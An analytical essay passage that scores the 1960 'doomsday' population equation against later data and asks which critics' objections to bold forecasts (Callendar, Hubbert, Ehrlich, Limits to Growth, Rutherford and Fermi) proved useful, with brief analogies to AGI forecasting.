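Most of the trends that researchers have scored grew at a roughly steady rate. In 1960, three researchers at the University of Illinois extended a trend whose growth rate was itself rising, and calculated that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) appeared in the leading journal *Science*. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-born physicist and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves, and Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were his students. When the day came, the population was about 8.3 billion, the figure given a month earlier in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026).

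Specialists dismissed the forecast almost at once, yet its formula tracked the world's population fairly well for more than thirty years before it failed.

### The equation

Let *N* be the number of people and *a* the growth rate per head, which is births minus deaths each year as a share of the population. The population then changes at the rate

d*N*/d*t* = *aN*.

If *a* is constant, growth is exponential. Biologists usually assume instead that *a* falls as a population becomes denser, because its members compete for food and predators find them more easily. The simplest version of this assumption produces the logistic S-curve, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in laboratory dishes reasonably well. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate. A larger population can then protect itself better and produce more,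 so *a* should rise with *N*. They assumed that

*a* = *a*₀*N*^(1/*k*),

where *a*₀ and *k* are constants to estimate from data. Substituting this into the first equation gives d*N*/d*t* = *a*₀*N*^(1 + 1/*k*). Collecting the terms in *N* on one side and integrating gives

*k* / *N*^(1/*k*) = *a*₀(*t*₀ − *t*),

where *t*₀ comes from the constant of integration. At the date *t*₀ the right-hand side is zero, and the left-hand side can be zero only if *N* is infinite. Writing *K* for (*k*/*a*₀)^*k* and rearranging gives the doomsday equation:

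*N* = *K* / (*t*₀ − *t*)^*k*.

The population becomes infinite by a fixed date, which is easiest to see when *k* is 1. Each doubling of the population then doubles the growth rate, so the next doubling takes half as long. If one doubling takes 40 years, the next takes 20, then 10, and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into 80 years. An exponentially growing population takes the same time for every doubling, so it is finite at every date.

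Von Foerster and his co-authors collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s and found the constants that fitted them best. These were *K* = 1.79 × 10¹¹, *k* = 0.990 and *t*₀ = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The formula typically missed the estimates by about 7%. *K* is the predicted population one year before doomsday, or 179 billion people. Spread over all the world's land, including deserts, they would be only about as crowded as people in Bangladesh are today, so most of the predicted crowding would come in the final year.

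The decimal in 2026.87 puts doomsday in mid-November, and November 13 was von Foerster's birthday. The population scientist Joel Cohen called the exact day a joke in an interview for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs 2026). He pointed to the margin of 5.5 years either way, which means doomsday could fall at any time from the spring of 2021 to the spring of 2032.

The paper made the forecast look safer than it was. It calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence available in his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Hindcasting checks predictions against observed outcomes, but nobody had observed a doomsday, so these figures show only that an early fit would have given much the same date as a later one. The paper also said that it was extrapolating only 4% beyond its last observation. That is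 true in years, but over those years the formula takes the population from under three billion to infinity.

The early data were also poor. The formula gives about 95 million people at the time of Christ, whereas most modern estimates are two to three times as high. Much of the two thousand years of data consisted of guesses, so it supported the trend less strongly than its length suggests.

### The letters to *Science*

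Newspapers around the world discussed the paper, and the cartoonist Walt Kelly drew a series of *Pogo* comic strips about it. *Science*, which had published the paper, printed a first batch of letters in response on 24 March 1961 (catalogued as Robertson, Bond and colleagues, 1961). Coale, a demographer, responded in June, and Harold Dorn, another population specialist, criticised the forecast in an article the following January. The authors replied each time, and their June reply was longer than the original five-page paper.

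Some critics gave reasons why the formula had to fail, such as the length of pregnancy. By the formula, the population doubles in about half the time left until doomsday, so from mid-2025 it would have to double in less than nine months. The growth it predicts becomes impossible even earlier. If a quarter of all people are women of childbearing age and each has a baby every year, the population grows by at most 25% a year, even if nobody dies. The formula passes that rate in late 2022.

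The length of pregnancy rules out an infinite population, but it is compatible with almost all of the forecast. The formula gives about 46 billion people for late 2022. Someone who knew only that pregnancy takes nine months would have had no reason to doubt the forecasts for 1975 or 2000.

Other critics said that growth must level off, as the S-curve does. Von Foerster and his co-authors had rejected the S-curve in their paper because flies and bacteria do not cooperate as people do. The critics were right in the end, but their argument, like the same argument about AI, does not establish when growth will stop, since a population could level off at four billion or at forty billion.

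Other criticism concerned who had written the paper. A footnote listed its authors as staff of an electrical engineering department. According to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*, Ansley Coale of Princeton wrote that most demographers had taken the paper as a joke. An outsider can't tell from this reaction alone whether the demographers were right.

The authors' lack of training in demography did matter in one respect. Demographers forecast a population by estimating how many children women of each age will have and how many people of each age will die. In 1960 they already knew that families in Europe and North America had become much smaller as those countries grew richer. The doomsday equation cannot account for such a change because it represents a population only by its total size. That omission was a much better argument against the forecast than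 the authors' department.

Dorn's criticism is the easiest to score because it was itself a forecast. His article, published in *Science* in January 1962 and reprinted in *World Population Growth* (Dorn, 1964), mocked the 1960 forecast by suggesting that it would prove unreliable in record time.

The authors answered Dorn in April 1962 under the title "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". Demographers use "projection" for a calculation of what would follow if certain assumptions held, and "forecast" for a claim about what will happen. The 1960 paper's subtitle is a projection in this sense, since it states that the population will approach infinity if it keeps growing as it has for two thousand years. Read that way, it is not refuted by an ordinary 13 November 2026. But the authors then cannot take credit for the years when the population matched the formula, because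 a projection is not a claim about those years either.

### Thirty good years

The table compares the formula with the UN's present estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 12% too low |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5% too low |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 12% too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | More than three times too high |

For the first three decades, the formula underestimated the population. In 1975 the mathematician James Serrin wrote to *Science* under the title "Is 'Doomsday' on Target?", and in 1987 Stuart Umpleby, a specialist in cybernetics, published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists both, along with the earlier exchanges. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to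 doomsday. The formula overtook the real population at about that time. It put the 2004 population at 8.3 billion, which is the actual population in 2026.

In 1990 Umpleby argued that the dispute resembled a scientific revolution as the philosopher Thomas Kuhn described it, with one way of seeing a subject displacing another. He said demographers assumed that population was stable, while natural scientists observed that it was not and took account of people's ability to communicate and so enlarge their resources. About four years after his article appeared, the formula's predictions began to exceed the actual population.

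The good match up to 1990 makes the theory behind the formula look better than it is. The formula requires the growth rate to rise with the population. Open Philanthropy reports that the rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The formula gave a growth rate of only 1.7% in 1968 and did not reach 2.1% until about 1980, when the real rate was already falling. By 1990 the formula gave 2.7%, while the world was growing at less than 2%. The totals agreed in 1990 because the formula had started too low and then grown too fast, and the two errors nearly cancelled.

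The growth rate therefore showed the break in the trend about 25 years before the totals did, although it was harder to see at the time because population figures for many countries were rough. Richard Fowler, a physicist at the University of Oklahoma, was still working with the equation's central idea in the 1980s. His *Binary Population Growth Processes* (1983) developed the mathematics of a rule under which the yearly increase depends on the square of the population, which is the doomsday equation with *k* equal to 1.

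Whether Dorn was right depends on what counts as unreliable. The assumption that growth would keep accelerating failed within eight years of publication. The formula's population totals stayed within about 12% of the actual figures for forty years, which is good for a long-range forecast. A reader in 1962 who took Dorn's remark to mean that the formula would soon give badly wrong population figures would have been misled.

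The case also shows a limit of Lindy's law, which uses only a trend's age. The law gives a 1,960-year-old trend about a 97% chance of lasting the further 66 years to doomsday and about a 0.5% chance of breaking within ten years, which is what happened. Since a population cannot become infinite, the trend was certain to break before November 2026, so the useful question was when it would break.

### Why growth slowed

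Growth slowed because people had fewer children. Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026) reports that the global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Growth peaked in 1968, while Paul and Anne Ehrlich's bestseller *The Population Bomb* was making fear of overpopulation mainstream.

Neither the length of pregnancy nor a shortage of food or land caused the slowdown. Critics who relied on such limits were right that growth would stop accelerating, but for the wrong reason. Their reason matters in judging their forecast, because a food shortage would probably have slowed growth at a different date and population size. The paper was right about food. It noted that technology had kept pace with population for over 100 generations and predicted that this would continue for at least three more. DeGeurin writes that it correctly assumed human ingenuity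 would keep the world mostly fed.

Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". That is true of the equation, but the paper ends with a discussion of smaller families. Von Foerster and his coauthors proposed a "peoplo-stat", which would control population roughly as a thermostat controls temperature. It would mean cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or a little over two children per family. They mentioned laws and heavier taxes on large families as ways to do it. The world's birth rate has since fallen by about that much, and women now have about 2.2 children on average. Some governments, most notably China's, used coercion, but birth rates also fell in many countries whose governments did not.

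The formula was wrong partly because it left out something its authors thought possible and desirable. The same can happen with any forecast that people may act on. It is hard to say whether the paper helped lower birth rates, since worry about population was already widespread.

### Whether the authors meant it

There is good evidence that von Foerster never expected infinite population. A 1960 report in Time magazine, *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, said he did not really believe the human race would breed itself to infinity in 66 years and was using the equation to get attention. Parts of the paper are plainly jokes. Running the formula backwards, the authors estimated that at most 15,000 "Abominable Coal Men", a reference to a fossil ape, lived in Tuscany 12 million years ago. They also dated a lone "Adam" to about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

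The historian Alan MacEachern went through von Foerster's papers at the University of Illinois. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern (2026) reports that the authors first planned for humanity to "choke" to death on doomsday, then changed it to the funnier "squeezed". Von Foerster had trained as a magician in Austria, and he never publicly admitted that the paper was anything but serious. When *Science* sent him a letter that it planned to publish, he wrote a withering reply, then learned that the letter was a joke and had to revise his reply in a hurry.

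MacEachern writes that von Foerster never returned to human demography after these exchanges. But a 1966 report from his laboratory is titled *The Numbers of Man, Past and Future*, so he seems to have kept some interest in the subject.

Other evidence suggests that von Foerster was serious about population growth, if not about the date. In November 1960 a housewife in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, wrote to him after reading about the paper in *Time*. She argued that population growth would soon come under control if women could choose how many children to have, and described women whose doctors and laws had left them no choice. Von Foerster replied that he agreed with everything she said and promised to use what influence he had. MacEachern does not claim that one letter settles what the paper was for, but it does suggest that von Foerster's preferred "peoplo-stat" may have been birth control rather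 than the taxes and laws the paper mentioned.

Luis Rocha, a scientist whose early career von Foerster supported, discussed the paper with him. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls that von Foerster wanted to show, tongue in cheek, how hopeless it is to assume that a complex system will keep behaving as it has. Von Foerster also wanted people to act before the planet's limits forced them to, Rocha writes. The 1960 paper supports the second claim better than the first, because its confidence that technology would feed three more generations rests on the kind of reasoning from past data that Rocha says von Foerster meant to discredit.

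Rocha was responding to a short article by the economist Javier Birchenall, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*, which *Science* published in October 2026. According to Rocha, Birchenall credits the 1960 paper with an innovative model and some successful predictions as well as an ultimate failure, but treats its date too solemnly. The two disagree less than Rocha's criticism suggests. Other people used von Foerster's formula to forecast real populations, and its record can be scored without knowing his intentions. His intentions do matter to anyone counting how often scientists are wrong when they make extreme forecasts. That count should probably leave this forecast out, or give it little weight, because von Foerster and his coauthors seem not to have believed it.

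The 1960 forecast would fit better in a list of dated predictions of the end of the world. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) compiles about 280 of these, from a Jewish sect that saw the revolt against Rome in 66–70 CE as the final battle to predictions of nuclear war. The world has survived every one whose date has passed. Someone using this list as a reference class in 1960 would have rightly dismissed doomsday, although the list, like the tally of AGI predictions, could not yet have included a correct prediction. It also would not have helped them estimate the population in 1990.

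Scott Alexander drew a different lesson in a 2019 essay (recorded by SSC Podcast, 2019). He argued that for most of history more people meant more inventions, which supported more people, and that this loop broke around 1960, when extra wealth stopped producing extra children. He thought AI might restore the loop, because money could then buy more researchers directly, and growth could accelerate again.

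### What the critics got right

The critics were right that the population would not become infinite, and Dorn was wrong to suggest that the formula would soon fail. A physical limit is enough to show that a trend cannot continue forever, but predicting that it will fail within the next decade requires knowing what is about to change.

Demographers' forecasts are a better test of whether their expertise deserved trust. In 1951 the UN expected between about 3 and 3.6 billion people in 1980. The real figure was about 4.4 billion, and the doomsday equation gives 4.0 billion, so the engineers' formula did better. But in 1958 the UN's middle projection for 2000 was about 6.3 billion, much closer to the true 6.1 billion than the formula's 6.9 billion. A reader in 1960 who chose the UN's latest figures over the equation would have had a more accurate forecast for 2000, and a far more accurate one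 for any later year. The UN's figures were also a specific alternative forecast, unlike the jokes about doomsday or the argument from pregnancy.

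## How other fields received bold forecasts

Demographers were right to reject the doomsday equation, but one case can't show whether critics are usually right about which forecasts will fail. Specialists also objected to four other forecasts that have had decades to come true or fail. They are Guy Callendar's claim that burning fuel was warming the planet, M. King Hubbert's date for the peak in American oil production, Paul Ehrlich's prediction of mass famine, and the warning of economic collapse in *The Limits to Growth*.

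### Callendar and global warming

Guy Callendar was a British steam engineer who studied the weather in his spare time. In *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature* (1938), he estimated that burning fuel had added about 150 billion tons of carbon dioxide to the air in half a century. He also averaged readings from 147 weather stations by hand and found that the land had warmed by about 0.3°C over fifty years, according to Climate Lab Book (2013), a blog by the climate scientist Ed Hawkins. From the way carbon dioxide absorbs heat, Callendar calculated that the extra gas had caused about half of the warming. That is roughly 0.03°C a decade, a rate he thought might increase, according to Nautilus' *The Part-Time Climate Scientist*.

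Callendar expected few scientists to believe him, and few did. Sir George Simpson, a leading meteorologist, called the rise of carbon dioxide and temperature together "rather a coincidence". Perkowitz (2021) writes in *The unconventional scientist who predicted that rising carbon dioxide levels would change the climate* that meteorologists also dismissed Callendar as a "non-expert". Simpson's better objection was that rising and sinking air carries much of the heat through the atmosphere, so he thought nobody could work out the temperature at the ground from radiation alone.

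Simpson's point about moving air was a sound criticism of Callendar's method. *The Sky is Rising!* (Archer and Pierrehumbert, 2011) adds that Callendar held the temperature of the atmosphere fixed. He also left out the heat trapped by the extra water vapour in warmer air, which the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius had included decades earlier. But the models scientists developed in the 1960s, which include air movement and water vapour, give at least as much warming as Callendar calculated.

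The "coincidence" objection looked good for a long time. Land temperatures fell slightly until about 1975, so anyone comparing the two men's views in 1970 would probably have sided with Simpson. Climate Lab Book attributes the pause in warming mainly to particles from burning fuel, which reflected sunlight and hid the effect of the carbon dioxide until rich countries cleaned up their air. Archer and Pierrehumbert think human influence did not stand out from natural variation until the 1970s. On that view, Callendar was wrong to see it in his 1938 temperatures, although he was right about the physics and his temperature record agrees well with modern ones.

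Callendar's forecast was also too cautious, though some specialists had found his claim too bold. He assumed people would keep emitting carbon dioxide at a constant rate, but emissions grew exponentially. Since the 1970s the world has warmed by about 0.2°C a decade, over six times the rate he calculated. He even thought a little warming would do good by keeping the glaciers away.

### Hubbert and the peak in American oil

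Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, forecast in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956) that US oil production would peak between about 1965 and 1970. He began with two facts about any oil region. Production starts at zero and must eventually return to zero, and the area under the production curve equals all the oil that will ever be extracted. Knowing that total limits the shapes the rest of the curve can take.

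Hubbert put total US oil at 150 billion barrels, of which companies had already pumped 52.5 billion. A symmetrical production curve peaks when half the oil has been pumped, here 75 billion barrels. That left 22.5 billion barrels before the peak, or about nine years of production at the 1955 rate of 2.42 billion a year, so the peak would come in about 1965. Hubbert then supposed that the total was 200 billion. Because production was still rising and would use up the extra oil quickly, raising the total by a third delayed the peak by only about five years, to about 1970.

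Companies at the time recovered only about a third of the oil underground, and Hubbert expected better methods to raise that share. He thought the improvement would come too slowly to delay the peak and would mostly make the later decline gentler.

Hubbert's critics disagreed about how much oil there was. Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, quotes Richard Gonzalez, who argued in 1957 that totals of 150 to 200 billion barrels would prove too low because of better techniques and new discoveries. Gonzalez thought 300 billion was reasonable. Vincent McKelvey of the US Geological Survey argued in 1962 that even a colleague's estimate of 590 billion was conservative, according to a list in Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament*. McKelvey later became the Survey's director, and his dispute with Hubbert lasted into the 1970s, according to *M. King Hubbert,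 “Peak Oil,” and U.S. Energy Policy*.

Production peaked in 1970 at 3.5 billion barrels. The date was right, though the peak was somewhat higher than the 3 billion on Hubbert's second curve, as Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away* notes. Output then fell, with interruptions, to 1.8 billion barrels in 2008. After that, companies combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which uses high-pressure fluid to crack rock, and got oil out of previously useless shale. Production passed the 1970 level in 2018 and reached 4.5 billion barrels in 2019. Deming puts the total extracted by the end of 2021 at 239 billion barrels, already 39 billion more than Hubbert's higher figure.

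Gonzalez had named the right cause, but it took half a century to reverse the decline. Hubbert was the better guide to 1975 for a reader in 1957, while Gonzalez was the better guide to 2019 for a reader in 2008. McKelvey's figures were poor guides in both cases. If the total were 590 billion barrels, half would be 295 billion, and American wells had still not produced that much by 2021.

Deming argues that Hubbert's paper gave reason to doubt his method. Hubbert discussed Ohio, where production had risen, peaked around 1896 and slowly declined. He also discussed Illinois, where explorers began using seismographs in 1937 and found enough oil for a second peak about four times as high as the first. He drew the national curve like Ohio's without explaining why it should not resemble Illinois's. Ohio's production has since exceeded its 1890s peak too. Deming's criticism is good, and someone could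 have made it in 1956. Deming also writes at length about Hubbert's support in the 1930s for technocracy, a movement that wanted engineers to run the economy in place of markets. That may help explain why Hubbert was so confident, but he held the same politics when he correctly forecast the 1970 peak.

The peak made Hubbert famous, and politicians then relied too much on the idea that oil would soon be scarce. President Jimmy Carter said in 1977 that world oil production could probably keep rising for only six or eight more years. McKelvey had to resign as the Survey's director soon afterwards. Hubbert had forecast in 1956 that world production would peak around 2000 at about two and a half times the 1956 level, but by 1977 it was already more than three times the 1956 level, and in 2018 it was higher still.

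### Ehrlich and the demographers

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who mainly studied butterflies, opened *The Population Bomb* by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. The Pulitzer Center's *The Unrealized Horrors of Population Explosion* (2015) lists bolder forecasts he made later. Ehrlich said the dead would include 65 million Americans. In 1970 he said "the end" would come within 15 years. He also said he would bet at even odds that England would not exist in 2000, which implies a probability of at least 50%.

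Ehrlich's evidence was thin. Merchant (2022), in *Environmental Malthusianism and demography*, notes that he could have checked whether places with faster population growth suffered more environmental damage, or built a simulation, but did neither. He treated pollution, crowding and hunger as effects of overpopulation without testing whether something else had caused them.

Merchant's history of the dispute begins in the 1920s, when the biologist Raymond Pearl treated a nation's population as a single thing that grows until it runs short of food. The statisticians Louis Dublin and Alfred Lotka worked instead from birth and death rates at each age. Both sides agreed that American population growth was slowing, but Pearl thought the country was near its limit, while Dublin and Lotka pointed to social and economic causes. In the 1930s the population grew more slowly than the biologists had forecast,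 although food was plentiful, and Pearl changed his mind. Demographers, who built on the statisticians' method, had won the argument at first. But their own warnings of a shrinking population soon failed too, because they had not expected the baby boom after the Second World War.

By 1968 the leading demographers rejected much of what Ehrlich was saying. Ansley Coale, a critic of the doomsday equation, argued in his presidential address to the Population Association of America that year that a much smaller population could poison the country's air and water just as easily. In 1970 Frank Notestein showed that pollution had grown far faster than population, so population could not be the main cause. Philip Hauser called talk of a population explosion "a smoke screen" for problems such as slums and racism.

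These objections were mostly about the United States and its environment, not about famine in Asia. Coale himself thought rapid population growth was bad for poor countries. In a 1958 study, he and the economist Edgar Hoover calculated that India's income per person would be 40% higher after 30 years if its birth rate halved, though Merchant points out that their starting assumptions determined the result. Demographers were right that Ehrlich blamed too much on population, but they can't take much credit for predicting that the famines would not happen. Merchant also warns against concluding that the demographers were right about population and the biologists were wrong.

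The demographers also kept most of their criticism private. Merchant and Grace (2024), in *Attending to history in climate change–demography research*, explain that public fear of overpopulation won support for the demographers' own family planning programmes. In 1970 an internal memo at the Population Council, which funded much of the field, described Ehrlich's campaign group as a cult with little basis in science. Newspaper readers saw little of this criticism, so anyone who judged the forecast by how many experts had publicly attacked it would have thought the experts agreed with Ehrlich much more than they did.

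Famines in the 1970s killed a few million people, not the hundreds of millions Ehrlich had forecast. A Genetic Literacy Project article strongly critical of Ehrlich uses figures from Our World in Data to compare decades. Famines that each killed more than 100,000 people took 29.7 million lives in the 1960s and 1.1 million in the 2010s. Most of the 1960s deaths happened in China's famine at the start of that decade, which government policy largely caused, so the fall partly reflects a single disaster.

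Farmers prevented much of the hunger Ehrlich expected by planting new high-yielding varieties of wheat and rice. India had a record wheat harvest in 1968, the year his book appeared. Plant breeders were best placed to see his forecast failing, but not all of them rejected his reasoning. Norman Borlaug, who won the 1970 Nobel Peace Prize for his work on the new wheat, said in his Nobel lecture that it had provided only a temporary reprieve and that population control was still essential, according to Environmental History's *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*.

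Ehrlich, who died in March 2026 at 93, never accepted that he had been badly wrong. In 2015 he said that timetables for disaster mean something different to people in his field, and that he would use even more apocalyptic language if he were writing then. But the timetable in his 1968 book mattered, because governments deciding on food aid needed to know what would happen in the 1970s. He urged the United States to stop sending food to India because he thought India was beyond hope.

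### The bet with Julian Simon

The economist Julian Simon expected people to respond to scarcity by using less, finding more and inventing substitutes. In 1980 he invited Ehrlich to choose any raw materials he thought would become more expensive. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. The contract, dated October 6, covered $200 worth of each metal. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) explains that Simon would pay the difference if the five metals together cost more in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if they cost less.

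All five metals became cheaper after inflation. The real price of the set fell by about 36%, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. This was more than 36% of $1,000 because they settled in 1990 dollars, and inflation had raised the original $1,000 to almost $1,600.

Several researchers have worked out who would have won the Simon–Ehrlich bet in other periods. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill*, checked every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Pooley and Tupy (2020), in *The Simon–Ehrlich bet re‐examined*, measured prices by how long an American manual worker had to work to buy the metals. They also repeated the analysis without wartime years, because the contract cancelled the bet if the United States was at war when it ended.

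| Analysis | Price measure | Share of bets Simon would have won |
|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | Adjusted for inflation | 38% |
| Our World in Data | Adjusted for inflation, each metal separately | About half |
| Pooley and Tupy | Hours of work | 54% |
| Pooley and Tupy, without wartime years | Hours of work | 70% |

The highest figure comes from choices that favour Simon. Wages have risen so much since 1900 that most goods now take fewer hours of work to buy, even if their price has not fallen. Wars also tend to make metals expensive. The lowest figure, from Kiel and colleagues, is less solid than it looks because its 99 periods overlap. For example, the bet for 1950 to 1960 shares nine years with the one for 1951 to 1961. The 109 years contain only about ten separate decades, and if each man had an even chance in each decade, Ehrlich would win at least six out of ten about 38% of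 the time.

Simon was therefore lucky in his decade, but the long record still counts against Ehrlich's theory. Our World in Data finds that the prices of the five metals have stayed at roughly the same level since 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. If growing demand had been exhausting the supply, prices should have risen steeply. The trend depends on the end date, however. Kirchner calculates in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* that Simon would have been ahead throughout the first 99 years of a bet begun in 1900, but by 2024 only copper and nickel were cheaper than at the start. Metal prices do not test Ehrlich's forecast of famine.

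### *The Limits to Growth*

Dennis Meadows and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *The Limits to Growth* in 1972 for the Club of Rome, a group of business people, officials and scientists. Their computer model, World3, linked population, farming, industry, pollution and resources such as metals and oil. For the "standard run", the team assumed that the past relationships between these would not change. In this simulation, industry grew until it had used up the easily reached resources, then shrank as the rest became more and more expensive to extract. Food production and population also fell.

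Deming describes the book as forecasting a collapse early in the twenty-first century. The team was less definite. They wrote that growth would reach its limits within a hundred years if trends continued, and some of their other runs avoided collapse. People also often accuse the book of forecasting that oil would run out by 1992, which comes from a table showing how fast growing demand can use up a fixed stock. If a stock would last *s* years at the present rate of use, and use grows at a rate *r*, it will last

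ln(1 + *rs*) / *r* years.

Known oil reserves would have lasted 31 years at the rate of use at the time, but the formula gives 20 years with use growing by 3.9% a year. Five times as much oil would last 155 years at a constant rate but only 50 with growth. The team used the calculation to argue that finding more oil adds less time than people expect. Growth in use also explains why an extra 50 billion barrels delayed Hubbert's peak by only about five years.

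By the early 1990s the world had used about as much oil as the table listed, yet known reserves had roughly doubled, because companies look for more oil as they use up what they have. Economists' main objection was that the model had no prices, so scarcity could not lead people to search for new supplies or switch to something else. William Nordhaus of Yale made this argument in 1973 against an earlier version. The same year, researchers at the University of Sussex showed that World3 no longer predicted collapse if technology kept stretching resources and cutting pollution by a few per cent every year. Henry Wallich, another Yale economist, dismissed the book in *Newsweek* as nonsense.

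Later data have matched the book's runs better than its reputation suggests. In 2008 the Australian physicist Graham Turner compared three of the runs with figures for 1970 to 2000 and found that the standard run fitted best. In 2021 the analyst Gaya Herrington used later data and found the closest fit with two other runs, one that assumed twice the resources and another that assumed rapid technical progress. But all of these runs show growth for most of the period they were compared on and diverge mainly in later decades. A good fit up to 2000 is therefore weak evidence of a coming collapse, just as the doomsday equation's good fit up to 1990 was no evidence that the population would become infinite.

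The standard run has begun to fail where it can be tested. It projected that industrial output per person would fall from about 2015, but output has kept growing apart from brief interruptions such as the 2020 pandemic. The economists' objection has held up well so far for metals and oil. It is less convincing for pollution, because most of it has no market price, so scarcity of clean air does not by itself make polluters change. Growing carbon dioxide emissions are the clearest example, and were among the trends that worried the team.

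### Which objections did best

| Forecast | Forecaster's background | Objections that named a cause | Other objections | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide is warming the planet (1938) | Engineer, outside the field | Moving air also sets temperature | Non-expert; coincidence | Right, and too cautious |
| US oil will peak by about 1970 (1956) | Geologist, inside the field | New methods and discoveries will add oil | Later, his politics | Right on the date; new peak after 2018 |
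| Mass famine in the 1970s (1968) | Biologist, outside the field | Pollution has other causes than population | Emotional, unscientific | Wrong |
| Growth will end in collapse (1972) | Systems modellers, outside the field | Prices and technology stretch supplies | Nonsense | No collapse so far |

Objections to a forecaster's tone, credentials or strangeness did not separate good forecasts from bad ones. Critics raised them as readily against Callendar, who was right, as against Ehrlich, who was wrong. Rejecting a forecast because of the forecaster's credentials would have been a mistake with Callendar but not with Ehrlich. Most bold forecasts fail, so a critic who calls all of them nonsense will often be right, but that verdict doesn't help anyone tell which ones will succeed.

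Objections that named a cause were not always right, but they were more useful than calling a forecaster a "non-expert" because they gave people something to check, such as drilling costs or the size of known reserves. Simpson was correct about air movement, but this did not reverse Callendar's conclusion. Gonzalez's point about new methods was correct but fifty years early. The economists' point about prices has been correct so far.

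The most useful objections to a bold forecast may be those based on a cause already at work. High-yielding wheat was growing in Indian fields in 1968, and families in rich countries were already having fewer children when von Foerster published the doomsday equation. By contrast, the methods that overturned Hubbert's curve were still decades away from doing so in 1957. In the dispute over AI, an objection based on a measured slowdown in power station construction would be useful in this way, while the complaint that AGI sounds like science fiction would not.

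Four cases cannot prove this. Anyone can find a rule that fits four known outcomes, and a worthless rule would get all four right one time in sixteen if each were a coin toss. The cases are not independent either. Hubbert, Ehrlich and *Limits* all reasoned from a fixed supply and growing demand, and new technology upset all three forecasts, although Hubbert's only much later, so they are closer to one test of that reasoning than to three tests of critics.

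The record of specialists is just as mixed. Meteorologists were wrong about the warming, and the Geological Survey was wrong about the 1970 oil peak. Demographers were mostly right about Ehrlich, and economists have so far been right about metals. Both sides of the oil dispute were specialists, so deferring to expertise would not have settled it. Of the three forecasters who were outsiders, one was right, but that is weak evidence about outsiders in general, because people remember amateurs mainly when they are spectacularly right or wrong.

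### Rutherford, Fermi and the use of famous stories

People often tell two stories about nuclear energy to show that experts dismiss new technology too easily. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, said that anyone who expected to get power from splitting atoms was talking "moonshine". The next morning, as the story goes, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and in December 1942 he oversaw the first nuclear reactor. The philosopher Toby Ord and the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky have both used these stories. Yudkowsky used them to argue that experts could still be calling AGI distant shortly before it arrived.

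Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting*, agreed with much of Ord and Yudkowsky's conclusion but thought their historical examples supported it less clearly than they implied. Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction partly because Rutherford's remark annoyed him, so the forecast helped cause its own failure. Ord notes that the idea may not have come the next day, and that Rutherford may have deliberately played down atomic energy because he feared what people would do with it, in which case the remark was not a forecast.

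When Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a remote possibility, the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, and Fermi said ten per cent. The success of the chain reaction does not show that 10% was a bad estimate. Judging that would require many of his forecasts, including the forgotten ones. But most people take "remote" to mean much less likely than 10%, so Fermi's wording would still have misled them. The story is better evidence about vague language than about physicists' judgement. An AI researcher who calls AGI by 2030 a remote possibility may also mean 10%, which is high enough to be worth preparing for.

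The greater difficulty is that writers choose such stories because the experts were wrong. Suppose that experts have dismissed 1,000 proposed technologies. If they were right 99% of the time, they made ten mistakes, and if they were right half the time, they made 500. A writer looking for a few embarrassing mistakes would find them in either case, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the stories are weak evidence of how often experts are right. Four mistaken dismissals would be much stronger evidence if they had been drawn at random. The chance that all four were mistaken would be one in 100 million if experts were right 99% of the time, and one in sixteen if they were right half the time.

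Famous stories can still refute a claim of near certainty. One counterexample is enough to disprove the claim that leading physicists are never wrong about what physics can do. The stories are also stronger evidence if there are few comparable cases. Most people would list nuclear weapons among the hundred most important inventions, so a surprise there suggests that surprises about important inventions are not extremely rare.

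The same caution applies to Callendar and Ehrlich, who are famous because of how their forecasts turned out. A fairer test would collect every bold forecast in a field's main journals over some period and have judges classify the objections before learning the outcomes. Fye's collection of technology forecasts is much larger than any list of famous cases, but it does not record what critics said about the forecasts at the time.

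## Which way reputation pushes forecasters and their critics

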